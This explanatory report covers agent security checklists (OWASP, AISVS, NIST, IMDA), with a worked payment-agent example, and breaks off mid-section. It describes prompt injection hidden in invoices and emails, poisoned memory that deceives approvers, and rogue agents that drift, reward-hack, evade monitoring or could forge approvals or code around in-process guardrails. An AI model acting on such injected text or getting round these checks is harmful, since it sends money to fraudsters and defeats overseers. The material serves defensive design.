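# Guardrails and human oversight controls in AI agent security checklists

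## AI agents, guardrails and human approval: the basic terms

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans steps and carries them out through software tools, with limited human intervention. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers and process paperwork. Because an agent can send an email or move money on its own, security bodies, governments and certifiers now publish lists of controls, or individual safeguards, for agents. Almost all of these lists include guardrails, which limit what an agent takes in, produces or does, and human approval for high-impact actions, which are those that are hard to reverse or damaging if wrong. The publishers disagree about what both terms cover and what evidence an assessor should accept. One may accept a written policy where another requires a test result.

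### How an agent works

An agent consists of at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools, according to the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US government's standards agency. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also lists written instructions and a memory that stores information for later use.

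The parts work in a cycle. The scaffolding software sends the model the instructions, the task and anything relevant from memory as text. The model replies with text, often a tool call, which is a request for the software to run a named tool with given values. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or a limit stops the run. The security non-profit OWASP describes a refinement called reflection, in which the agent evaluates its past actions and their results to decide what to do next.

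Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call the sequence of steps an agent takes an execution path, and have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. The same agent with the same task may take a different path on the next run, so an engineer cannot read through the steps in advance to see what it will do, as they could with a conventional program.

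A company might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. This report later assesses this payment agent against all the checklists. The agent has four tools. One reads the invoices mailbox, one looks up purchase orders and supplier records, one sends replies to suppliers, and one submits payments to the company's bank. When an invoice arrives, the model picks out the supplier, amount and account number, requests the matching purchase order and compares the two. It then either requests a payment or drafts a question to the supplier.

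If the payment agent misreads an invoice, the wrong sum leaves the bank, whereas a chatbot's misreading produces a wrong figure that someone can ignore. NIST restricts its notice to agents that can make persistent changes, such as payments, outside the agent system itself. IMDA counts payments as irreversible, along with permanent deletions and sent messages. It also warns that an agent may call the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong input, and that an early mistake can grow as later steps build on it. If the agent misplaces a decimal point at the first step of the invoice task, the last step requests payment of the wrong sum, even if every step in between correctly processes the figure it receives.

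Attackers cause other errors deliberately. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. This works because the company's instructions and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, an invoice might contain a line in tiny type with instructions to skip the purchase-order check and pay a different account. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, describes a similar case in which an attacker puts malicious prompts in a phishing email and the agent monitoring the mailbox downloads malware.

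### Where a limit can sit

A model only produces text. Software outside it carries out actions such as reading data, sending messages and making payments, so limits can be set at several points. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) bases its method on this split. The model proposes an action, and a control point outside the model authorises it, sends it for approval or denies it.

An input filter scans the incoming email before the model receives it and holds back anything that looks like an attack. An output filter scans the model's reply before it is sent, and could stop one that contains another supplier's bank details. Filters often rely on classifiers, which are models trained to label text, and classifiers miss some of what they should catch. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that strong input controls only partly mitigate many common risks.

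Tool permissions determine which tools an agent has and what each one can access. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The payment agent needs to read supplier records but not change them, so its credentials should give it read-only access. An injected request to update a supplier's bank details in the accounting system then fails, even if the model tries to carry it out. The rule is much older than AI agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found widespread agreement among respondents to NIST's notice that basic security principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting.

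They need adapting partly because permissions usually treat each action separately. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to read a database and send email can leak the database, and that access control cannot distinguish harmful from harmless uses of the two permissions together. The payment agent poses this risk because it can look up supplier records and write to suppliers.

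A sandbox is a closed environment whose contents cannot affect other systems. The payment agent could open attachments in one, so that a malicious file could not reach the accounts or the bank. A budget caps quantities such as money, tool calls or steps. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, where the human resources director authorises each monthly run in advance. The authorisation limits the bank transfer to base salary plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the authorised scope. Such a limit caps the loss from a fraudulent payment but does not detect the fraud.

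An approval gate blocks a proposed action until it has received and verified a person's approval. Under Song's two tests, the system must halt and save its state before anything changes outside it, and must then behave correctly whether the person approves or refuses. The approval must also apply only to the specific item on the screen, so a manager who agrees to pay $4,200 to one supplier has not agreed to the agent's next request. If nobody answers, IMDA recommends that the system deny the action by default.

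Monitoring records what the agent does and raises an alert when something looks wrong. For each tool call, OWASP's *Input threats* suggests logging the tool's name, the values it received, the identity that invoked it, and whether a human approved the call or the agent acted alone. Without the approval field, an auditor cannot show that the approval gate worked. Monitoring can stop an action only if an alert leads to a pause or a person acts on it.

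The last resort is a kill switch, which lets a person stop an agent immediately. It may come too late for an action already in progress. Song makes this point about interfaces, where pressing stop does not cancel a change under way unless the transaction can be rolled back, which is not possible for many bank transfers.

### Guardrails and alignment controls

In the narrow sense, a guardrail is a content filter. Microsoft uses the word roughly this way on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, where a guardrail is a named set of controls that uses classifiers to flag risks. Guardrails for agents are still in preview, and one assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on its underlying model. The developer chooses which of four points the classifiers scan: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. If the developer chooses only the input and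 final output, the classifiers don't scan tool calls or responses. That would matter a good deal for the payment agent, because it receives the invoice in a tool response and makes the payment through a tool call.

In the broad sense, a guardrail is any enforced limit on an agent's inputs, outputs or actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the term this way, with examples ranging from lists of forbidden actions to anomaly detection and machine-learning filters. IMDA's usage falls between the two senses. It defines guardrails as measures that monitor and constrain behaviour before, during or after an action, but puts access controls and human approvals in separate categories. Because usage varies, a company could truthfully say that its payment agent has guardrails even if the agent only filters hateful language and has no limit on payments.

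An alignment control is a measure meant to keep an agent's behaviour in line with what its operators intend. Suppose a clerk asks the payment agent for a list of overdue invoices, and the agent starts paying them. The suppliers are genuine, the amounts are within budget and the text is inoffensive, so a content filter, a permission check and a spending cap would all let the payments through. Catching the error requires comparing the action with the task. Microsoft's Task Adherence does this by checking an agent's planned actions against its instructions before they run. When it detects a misaligned tool call, it returns a risk flag and a reason. Microsoft offers the check as one of the controls inside a guardrail, so its product categories don't match the conceptual ones.

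In *Governing AI Agent Behavior*, Copty, Haiby and Hen (2026) distinguish the intent of the user, the developer and the organisation, and point out that an agent can follow its user's intent while violating the other two. For example, if a clerk tells the payment agent to pay a friend's fake invoice and it complies, it follows the clerk's intent but helps defraud the employer. A check that looks only at the user's request would allow the payment.

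### Enforced limits and written instructions

Developers often begin by writing the limit into the prompt, such as "never pay more than $5,000 without approval". Kaptein and colleagues accept that this instruction makes an agent statistically less likely to break the rule, but nothing prevents the action if the model ignores or misreads the instruction, or if an injected instruction overrides it. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but the argument doesn't need them because it depends only on where the rule is enforced. If the payment software itself rejects any request above $5,000 that lacks verified approval, enforcing that rule no longer depends on the model's compliance.

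In its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA also recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a guardrail in the prompt. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to put into fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a model-based check can work best. Kaptein and colleagues note that many software guardrails run inside the agent's own process, so an agent that can write code could in principle write code to get around them too.

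NIST and IMDA use "system-level" differently. NIST groups prompt engineering with tool restrictions under "agent system-level controls", while IMDA uses "system-level" to mean the opposite of prompt-based. An assessor who reads that a limit is system-level therefore still needs to find out what happens when the model doesn't follow it.

### In the loop and on the loop

An agent with a human in the loop must wait for a person's decision before it acts, while an agent with a human on the loop acts without waiting as a person watches and can step in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both, with mandatory approval for decision-making steps and live monitoring with the power to interrupt.

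IMDA has a finer scale with four levels. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only for critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. The first three put a human in the loop for at least some actions. The fourth puts a human on the loop only if someone watches during the run, because a later audit cannot stop an action. Even a live observer may be too slow. IMDA warns that agents act so fast that it is hard to catch unauthorised actions before they do harm.

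Kaptein and colleagues argue that human approval settles only whether one action is acceptable at the moment the agent proposes it. Earlier steps may already contain a violation, and a reviewer with a lot of text to read and little time may simply click yes.

### Five kinds of checklist

The simplest checklist is a page of yes/no questions. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Safety Checklist* (2026), by the chief executive of the compliance company Sprinto, includes these three:

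- "Does the AI make changes autonomously?"
- "Can admins restrict which data the AI can access?"
- "Can AI features be disabled immediately?"

A manager could answer yes to all three questions about the payment agent in a minute. A yes to the first is a warning, while a yes to either of the others is reassuring, but the list sets no standard of proof for any of them. The third yes might rely on a switch that nobody has ever tried during a payment run. The list also includes a question about written guidance for employees under guardrails, though such guidance enforces nothing and so fits neither sense of the word.

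The longer documents that people use as checklists fall into five kinds.

| Kind | Who writes it | Does it bind? | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Security communities and non-profits | No | Nothing; it names dangers to consider |
| Verification standard | Security communities or standards bodies | Only by choice or contract | A tester confirms each applicable requirement |
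| Official guidance | Government agencies | Usually not | Usually nothing formal; an organisation says it follows the advice |
| Certification scheme | Standards bodies or private companies | Only by choice or contract | An independent auditor finds that the criteria are met |
| Law | Legislatures | Yes, for those within its scope | Meeting the legal duties, with regulators and courts as final judges |

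OWASP's risk lists for agents belong in the first row. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat OWASP's work as a taxonomy of risks for working out what could go wrong. A verification standard sets requirements instead. The *AI Security Controls Inventory*, an appendix to a draft of OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, ties each technique to a numbered requirement, such as 5.1.2 for multi-factor authentication in high-risk operations. A tester can check that requirement on a running system and record the result.

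The six agencies' guidance comes with a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice. Conventus Law classes Singapore's framework as non-binding guidance, whereas the European Union's AI Act is law.

eSecurity Planet asks whether the vendor complies with ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A certified vendor can still sell a payment agent without an approval gate if its own risk assessment did not call for one. If a buyer writes a voluntary standard into a purchase agreement, the seller must meet every requirement in it for that buyer.

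## OWASP's risk lists for agents

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community under a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance. Its Top 10 lists have become a common baseline in company security programmes, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. OWASP began a list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) in 2023, and in 2025 it added a broad catalogue of threats to agents, numbered T01 to T17. HUMAN Security's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) describes the later Top 10 for agents as narrower and more operational than that catalogue.

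OWASP released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) reports more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. A review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated the list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by the list's leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, also names board members from Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. The list therefore draws on wide technical knowledge, but some of the people who shaped it work for companies that sell agents or products to secure them.

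### The ten risks

| Code | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent's goals or plans |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or reuses credentials that give it too much access |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party tool, plugin or agent is malicious, or someone has tampered with it |
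| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent generates or runs harmful code |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory distorts later decisions |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and tools |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person trusts the agent too much and approves something harmful or reveals sensitive information |
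| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent drifts from its purpose, or an attacker compromises it, and it causes harm |

The codes are a safer reference than the names, because OWASP's press release calls the first risk "Agent Behavior Hijacking", which is not its name in the list. According to the security vendor Fidelis Security, each entry has a description, common vulnerability patterns, example attacks and mitigations. In *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, the assessment company LatticeFlow reworded the mitigations as 41 controls, and it has written pass/fail checks for some of them.

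### Least agency

OWASP introduced the principle of least agency with the list. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as giving an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The security vendor ThreatLocker describes it as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where agentic behaviour adds no value.

Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, whereas least agency also limits what it can decide alone. The payment agent needs access to the bank, so least privilege lets it keep the payment tool. Under least agency, the company also has to ask whether the model should decide when to pay. The model could extract the supplier, amount and account number from the invoice, and ordinary code could compare them with the purchase order, applying the same rule every time. If the company wants the model to decide, it can require approval before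 the payment is made.

ThreatLocker's account covers both options, since it includes the conditions under which an agent can use a tool and the actions it can take without oversight. But "minimum" is a matter of judgement, so two companies could apply the principle in good faith to identical payment agents and set different limits.

### Goal hijack and tool misuse

In a goal hijack, an attacker replaces the agent's objective with a new one, for example through prompt injection. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes attackers hiding goals in PDFs, emails or the output of other agents. The invoice with a line in tiny type is an example of a goal hijack.

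The first remedy is to treat all natural-language input as untrusted. In LatticeFlow's version, this includes uploaded documents, emails, calendar entries and messages from other agents, which must pass through safeguards before they can influence the agent's plans or tool calls. The operator should also lock the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, and keep a record of every version. Monitoring should compare the agent's behaviour with a baseline and raise an alert if its goals change unexpectedly. An alignment control can also check the intent of both the user and the agent before a high-impact action.

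OWASP asks for human approval of high-impact actions and of actions that would change the agent's goal. LatticeFlow also requires human approval for changes to the goals in the system prompt. But when an agent proposes something outside its original task, LatticeFlow accepts confirmation from a person, a platform guardrail or a policy engine (software that tests actions against set rules). A rule that permits any payment under $5,000 to a known supplier could therefore confirm such a payment without anyone seeing the invoice.

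Tool misuse can happen even when an agent stays within its permissions. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's input makes the agent treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its permitted email tool to send the summary and the affected data outside the company. The harm comes from combining permitted actions, as with the database and email permissions that Kaptein and colleagues discuss.

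LatticeFlow's controls for this risk start with a profile for each tool that limits the tool's access, how often the agent can call it and which network addresses it can contact. A sandbox blocks all other addresses. The software checks each tool's full name and version so that a fake tool with a similar name can't replace it, and refuses ambiguous calls. Tamper-proof logs and monitoring for unusual sequences of tool calls help expose misuse that the other controls don't stop.

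Here a person must see a plan or a dry run and then confirm any high-impact or destructive action, such as deleting, transferring or publishing. A payment is clearly a transfer. It is less clear whether the rule covers an email that discloses one supplier's bank details to another, although IMDA counts sent messages as irreversible. If the company leaves emails off its list of high-impact actions, the agent can send that email without approval.

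### The approver as a target

ASI09 covers attacks on the person who approves an agent's actions. Sotiropoulos describes an AI assistant that calls a supplier payment safe because "policy requirements were verified". A poisoned memory entry influenced the verification, and the finance operator approves a fraudulent payment. The approval gate worked as designed, since the agent waited and an authorized person decided, but that person relied on false information.

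Velida's *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents* works through OWASP's nine recommendations for this risk, using the example of Biotrackr, a personal project whose agent answers questions about health data. OWASP's first recommendation is "multi-step approval or 'human in the loop'" before the agent accesses extra sensitive data or takes risky actions. Extra approval steps alone add little protection against deception, because two managers who read the same false summary may both approve the payment.

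OWASP also recommends showing the approver a plain-language risk summary that the model has not generated, because an attacker who controls the model's output also controls any explanation it writes. For the payment agent, ordinary code could show the invoice's account number next to the one in the supplier's record and display a warning if they differ. The manager could then spot the fraud even if the agent reported that everything matched.

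OWASP also recommends cues such as "low certainty" or "unverified source" to make people question high-impact actions. Velida points out that models present calculated and invented figures with the same confidence, so the agent's tone is a poor guide. Velida suggests basing the warning level on the type of question, the number of tools used and any errors. Biotrackr already shows which tools the agent called for each answer. A similar display would help the payment manager, because if the agent reports checking the purchase order but never called the lookup tool, it almost certainly didn't check it.

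The remaining measures cover suspicious behaviour and the design of the approval screen. Users should be able to report suspicious interactions, and a report should trigger a review or temporarily restrict the agent. SecureFlag includes a rule that previews must have no side effects, so that opening a proposed payment can't start it. It also advises against persuasive or emotional language in safety-critical steps and recommends training users to recognise manipulation. OWASP also asks for tamper-proof records and for alerts when an agent skips a validation step or departs from its approved workflow.

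Velida's project has only some of these measures. All 12 of its tools are read-only, which Velida counts as "a form of implicit confirmation", although the agent never asks anyone to confirm anything. The recommendation has no test attached, so a developer can interpret it this loosely. Read-only tools are still a sensible design for a single user's health data, and Velida openly lists what is missing, including a button for reporting bad answers and storage that administrators can't alter.

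### Rogue agents

ASI10 covers agents that depart from their intended purpose, whether or not an attacker started the problem. LatticeFlow lists goal drift, hijacked workflows, self-replication and reward hacking among the causes. In reward hacking, an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Sotiropoulos warns that an agent that departs from its purpose may evade monitoring, and compares it to an insider threat, a trusted employee who works against the company.

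Of the measures Sotiropoulos recommends, those for detection and containment address this risk most directly. Operators should watch for behavioural drift, unexpected tool use and new communication partners. Rate limits and separation between agents restrict the damage. Regular red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, should include rogue behaviour. Microsoft adds that agents built in its Copilot Studio can't change their own logic unless someone republishes them, and that administrators can disable them.

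Sotiropoulos lists per-action approval among the preventive measures for the ten risks as a whole. This approval can stop a rogue payment agent from sending money if the agent can't reach the bank another way and the approver doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing. It is much weaker against slow drift. A manager who sees one reasonable payment at a time may not notice that the agent has gradually come to favour one supplier over several months, but monitoring all the payments together could reveal this.

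### Excessive Agency and the 2026 ranking

OWASP published the third version of its other AI list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, on August 4, 2026. Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third. The term covers damaging actions that result from an LLM's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Its main causes are excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

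The payment agent could have all three faults. A supplier tool that can edit records when the agent only needs to read them has excessive functionality. Credentials that give access to the whole accounting system are excessive permissions, and the freedom to pay any sum without approval is excessive autonomy. OWASP advises developers to minimise the number of tools and what each can do and access. Least agency addresses the same problem, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they began their work on agents because they wanted to go deeper than the earlier discussion of excessive agency.

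The 2026 edition also has a new scoring method. Cyber Security News reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and repositories of AI harms, and that 6,639 of these incidents had enough detail to classify. The community vote counted for roughly 75% of the score. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* gives the same figures and adds that the incident data counted for 25%. OWASP's own announcement (2026) mentions only "thousands" of incidents and gives no weights.

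With these weights, the vote dominates. If votes and incidents are each scored from 0 to 1, a risk with the highest possible vote and no incidents would score 0.75. To beat it, a risk with the highest incident score would need a vote score above two-thirds.

Prompt injection ranks first, although OWASP acknowledges that it would miss the top ten if the ranking used incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low incident count to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the danger. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require more than incident totals, such as figures on attempted attacks or a comparison of similar systems with and without defences.

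Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, says Excessive Agency is the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. That agreement strengthens the case for ranking it highly. Its rise from sixth to third may partly reflect the new ranking method, since CyberSaint notes that earlier editions relied on expert consensus. The ranking is a reasonable guide to what a security team should look at first, but it does not give the probability that a particular agent will fail or show how much any mitigation would reduce that probability.

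Misinformation, which rose from ninth to seventh, can also mislead a human approver, even without an attacker. OWASP defines it as false or unsupported output that seems credible enough to influence a decision, and ranks it among the top risks by number of incidents. If the payment agent misreads a purchase order and confidently reports a match, the manager has the same false information as in the fraud that Sotiropoulos describes.

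### Using a risk list as a checklist

Companies use the agentic list to judge individual systems. Galileo's vendor page, *OWASP ASI01*, calls it the standard that security chiefs use to evaluate whether agents are ready for production. But the list sets no passing threshold, such as a minimum number of remedies or a standard for how well they must work.

Vendors choose their own controls for OWASP's risks. Microsoft maps its products to the risk codes, and for ASI09 it cites controls that prevent data leaks and detect risky or non-compliant interactions. These controls may be useful, but they are unlikely to stop a manager misled by a false summary from approving a fraudulent payment.

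LatticeFlow goes further and defines pass/fail checks for agents on Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents platform. One check passes if the system prompts tell the agents to treat input as untrusted and apply safeguards, but injected instructions may override those in the prompts. Another check, for validation of tool outputs, fails for every operator, however careful, because the platform doesn't support adding that validation.

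LatticeFlow uses the same human-approval check for at least five of the ten risks, including goal hijack, tool misuse and trust exploitation. The check requires an approval gate on every action that the operator has designated as high-risk. If the operator designates only payments above $50,000, the payment agent can pass while sending $49,000 without approval. The check is also weak against trust exploitation (ASI09), because an attacker may deceive the person approving the action. LatticeFlow does not check for independent risk summaries, clearer approval screens or staff training, the controls that address this deception most directly.

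OWASP wrote the list to raise awareness, and its download page calls the list a "clear starting point" for reducing risk (OWASP, 2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* recommends it as a shared vocabulary and for threat modelling, in which a team compares a planned agent with known risks early on. Even without a score, a team planning the payment agent could improve its design by using ASI09 to ask who will approve payments, what the approvers will see and whether the agent can influence what they see.

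OWASP has itself blurred the list's purpose. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call it "The Benchmark for Agentic Security" in the title of their announcement, and they launched an Adoption Challenge that offers organisations "recognition" and "certification". A buyer who sees such a certificate would still need to know what was tested. Two other OWASP projects are closer to what an assessor needs. Its verification standard turns safeguards into testable requirements, and the Agent Control Standard, donated to OWASP in 2026, covers enforcing limits while an agent runs.

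## OWASP's verification standard: human approval as a testable requirement

OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) lists security requirements for AI systems that an assessor can check. Version 1.0, released in 2026, has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, covering subjects from training data to monitoring. Chapter 9 (C9) covers agents. Jim Manico founded the project and leads it with Otto Sulin, Rico Komenda and Russ Memisyazici. They modelled it on OWASP's older standard for web applications.

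OWASP presents AISVS as the detailed controls against the risks in its Top 10 lists. Developers can build the requirements into automated tests, auditors can check them one by one, and buyers can cite them when evaluating vendors.

Every requirement has a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 is the baseline for all AI systems, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP advises most production systems to reach at least this level. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other settings that need defences against sophisticated attackers. The payment agent handles suppliers' bank details and moves money, so Level 2 is the lowest sensible target. But each organisation picks its own target based on its view of the risk, so a company could choose Level 1 for the payment agent and truthfully report that it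 had passed.

OWASP says AISVS is not a governance framework or risk management method, and refers readers to ISO 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and compliance guides for the EU's AI Act. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard argues that governance documents alone don't prove that controls work, and that AISVS supplies the technical layer they refer to. Beard's employer, LRQA, sells security testing and so gains from this argument, but the argument is sound, because a policy that requires approval for payments doesn't show that the payment software waits for approval.

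### What happened to the chapter on human oversight

Early drafts of AISVS ended with a chapter called "Human Oversight and Trust". It was chapter 13 at first, and became chapter 14 when OWASP added a chapter on the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. Version 1.0 dropped both the oversight chapter and the privacy chapter.

OWASP gives no reason in its description of version 1.0. The most likely reason is the boundary with governance, since who may approve what is company policy, not a property of software. OWASP's drafting principles also exclude subjective or aspirational guidance, and "trust" is hard to test.

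The April 2026 draft of the agent chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, shows that OWASP split human approval across three parts of the standard. Chapter 9 covered the approval gate, section 14.2 covered the policy defining which decisions are high-risk and who may approve them, and requirement 13.7.4 covered the log of approvals. The draft called for separate evidence of each, since a company can have a sound gate but a careless policy, or have both but keep no log.

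In version 1.0, C9 covers most of the parts of oversight that a tester can check on a running system. Beard lists human approval and kill switches among the chapter's subjects, and it has a section on shutdown that its April draft lacked. Chapter 12 now covers monitoring and logging. OWASP removed several logging requirements from C9 before the release, including one for kill-switch activations, apparently to keep logging in one place. An assessor who examines only C9 may therefore not ask for the record of approvals.

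OWASP's standard no longer has a chapter on which decisions need a person, and its exclusion of governance suggests that companies should look for that policy elsewhere. This matters because LatticeFlow's check lets an operator decide that only payments above $50,000 are high-risk. C9 narrows this loophole by naming financial transfers of any amount among the actions that need approval. The loophole remains because the named actions are only examples and an operator still has to draw up the full list.

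Other details changed between the April draft and the release. The draft's requirement 9.4.4 covered the regular replacement of an agent's credentials and their rapid revocation after a suspected compromise. Version 1.0 has a shorter requirement under a new number, C9.4.3: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The requirement for each agent to have its own cryptographic identity moved from Level 1 to Level 2. OWASP advises including the version when citing a requirement, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, because the text under a given number can change between versions.

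### The safeguards in chapter C9

The table sorts the main safeguards, using "guardrail" broadly to mean any enforced limit. The wording and levels follow the April draft, except for shutdown, so testers should use the final text in version 1.0.

| Safeguard | What a tester verifies | Lowest level | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | The software that runs the agent caps its time, tokens, spending and number of parallel tasks | 1 | Guardrail |
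| Approval gate | The software blocks high-impact actions until it has verified a person's approval | 1 | Guardrail, though the approver can also check the action against the task |
| Tool isolation | Each tool runs in a sandbox with only the access it needs | 1 | Guardrail |
| Authorisation | Enforced policies limit which tools the agent can call and with what values | 1 | Guardrail |
| Policy constraints | A gate tests each proposed action against fixed rules | 1 | Guardrail |
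| Outcome checks | Checks after the action compare the result with the intended outcome | 2 | Alignment control |
| Shutdown | A person can halt the model immediately | 1 | Guardrail, once someone uses it |

Budgets protect against runaway behaviour, such as an agent that repeats a failed purchase-order lookup all night. At Level 1, each run has its own limits. Level 2 adds circuit breakers, which end a run that exceeds its budget, and counters that add up spending across a whole chain of requests. For example, if the payment agent starts 40 separate runs for 40 invoices and each stays within a limit of 2 euros for model use, the total can still reach 80 euros. A limit of 50 euros on the chain would stop the spending before then. The April draft requires the limit to operate inside the software that runs the agent's cycle, so a cap on tokens at the entrance to the model's interface doesn't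 count.

This section does not make clear whether "monetary spend" includes the payments an agent makes or only the cost of running it. To cap the payment agent's daily transfers, a company should rely on the sections on authorisation and policy constraints, which apply directly to the values in a tool call.

Tool isolation limits the damage from a faulty or malicious tool. A sandbox restricts the files, network addresses and operating-system functions that each tool can use. If a tool exceeds its time or resource limit, the software must end it rather than let it continue in a degraded state. The software must also check the tool's output against a strict format and security policies before passing it to the model. For the payment agent, this check could reject an account number with too few digits. It is much less useful against an injected instruction in a free-text field such as "notes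 to customer", where any sentence has a valid format.

The section on authorisation requires, at Level 2, that application code or a policy engine make access decisions, and that nothing the model writes can override them. If the payment agent's model writes "the finance director has already authorised this", that has no effect on whether the payment goes through. Another Level 2 requirement keeps passwords and keys out of the text the model receives, so an attacker who manipulates the model can't get it to repeat the bank credentials.

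When an agent acts for someone, the software must check both the agent's permissions and the person's, and refuse the action if either set doesn't allow it. Suppose a clerk who has no authority to make payments asks the payment agent to pay an invoice. The agent's permissions allow the payment, but the clerk's don't, so the software refuses it. Without this rule, anyone who could send the agent a message could use its access to the bank.

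The draft's section on intent is meant to prevent actions that are "technically authorized but unintended". Its Level 1 requirement is a guardrail, because it tests proposed actions against fixed rules, such as a list of permitted accounts or a cap on side effects, without examining intent. The alignment controls come at Level 2, where checks after the action must confirm that the intended outcome occurred, look for unintended side effects and trigger containment if they find a mismatch.

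If an agent pays overdue invoices that a clerk only asked it to list, the outcome check, which runs after the action, can catch the error and stop further payments, but the first transfers may already be with the bank. An earlier draft required users to confirm their intent before any high-impact action. By April, OWASP had removed that requirement, which largely overlapped with the approval gate. It is therefore largely up to the person approving a payment to check that it matches the task the agent was given.

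Version 1.0 requires a manual kill switch at Level 1 that immediately halts the model and its outputs. At Level 3, the stop command must travel through a channel separate from the software that runs the agent, because that software might not carry out the command if it is frozen or compromised. A tester should also check that the company can stop the payment software, because halting the model doesn't remove transfers the payment agent has already queued. For groups of agents, the April draft also required a shutdown that takes effect within a preset response time and prevents the agents from starting new ones.

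### The approval gate, step by step

Suppose the payment agent reads an invoice for 4,800 euros, finds a matching purchase order and requests a payment. The request is a tool call containing the amount, supplier, account number and invoice number. At Level 1, the software must hold the call until it has received and verified a person's explicit approval. The draft's examples of actions that need this approval are financial transfers, code releases, changes to user access, destructive deletions and external notifications. External notifications probably include the agent's emails to suppliers, which the agentic Top 10 does not clearly cover.

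At Level 2, the gate first puts the request into canonical form, a fixed way of writing it, so that the same payment always produces identical data. It then shows the finance manager every parameter without shortening or changing it. A screen that showed only the last four digits of the account number or rounded the amount to 5,000 euros would fail. The screen can also include a plain-language summary, as long as the summary doesn't replace the parameters. Complete display works well for a payment with four fields, but a reviewer shown a 2,000-line code change may take in very little of it.

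When the manager approves, the software cryptographically ties the approval to the payment, the requester's identity and the agent's execution context. The draft doesn't define "execution context", but it could reasonably include the particular run, the company account and whether the system is live or a test copy.

The software can create this tie with a digital signature or a message authentication code (MAC), and the draft accepts either. With a signature, the approver signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A MAC uses the same secret key to create and check approvals, so any system that can check an approval can also create one. If the payment agent can reach the software that stores a MAC key, it may be able to forge the manager's approval, so a company that uses a MAC should keep the key isolated from the agent.

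Each approval also contains a nonce, a number that the system uses only once. After the gate accepts an approval, it rejects any later request with the same nonce. The nonce also distinguishes genuine payments that look identical. If the company owes the supplier 4,800 euros in both May and June, the manager approves each payment separately.

An approval has a set maximum lifetime, after which the gate rejects it. Version 1.0 also limits how long a request can wait for an answer. If the manager is on holiday and nobody responds in time, the system must block the payment.

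The last requirement, at Level 3, covers rollback. Where reversal is feasible, the company must define and test compensating actions, which undo or offset a change that has gone wrong. If the bank accepts the transfer but the accounting system crashes before recording it, a compensating action could enter the missing record or ask the bank to return the money. Because the requirement applies only "where feasible", a company can meet it without being able to recover the 4,800 euros.

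### The rule as a formula

OWASP sets out binding, single use and expiry as separate requirements. Together they amount to one rule for when the gate accepts an approval:

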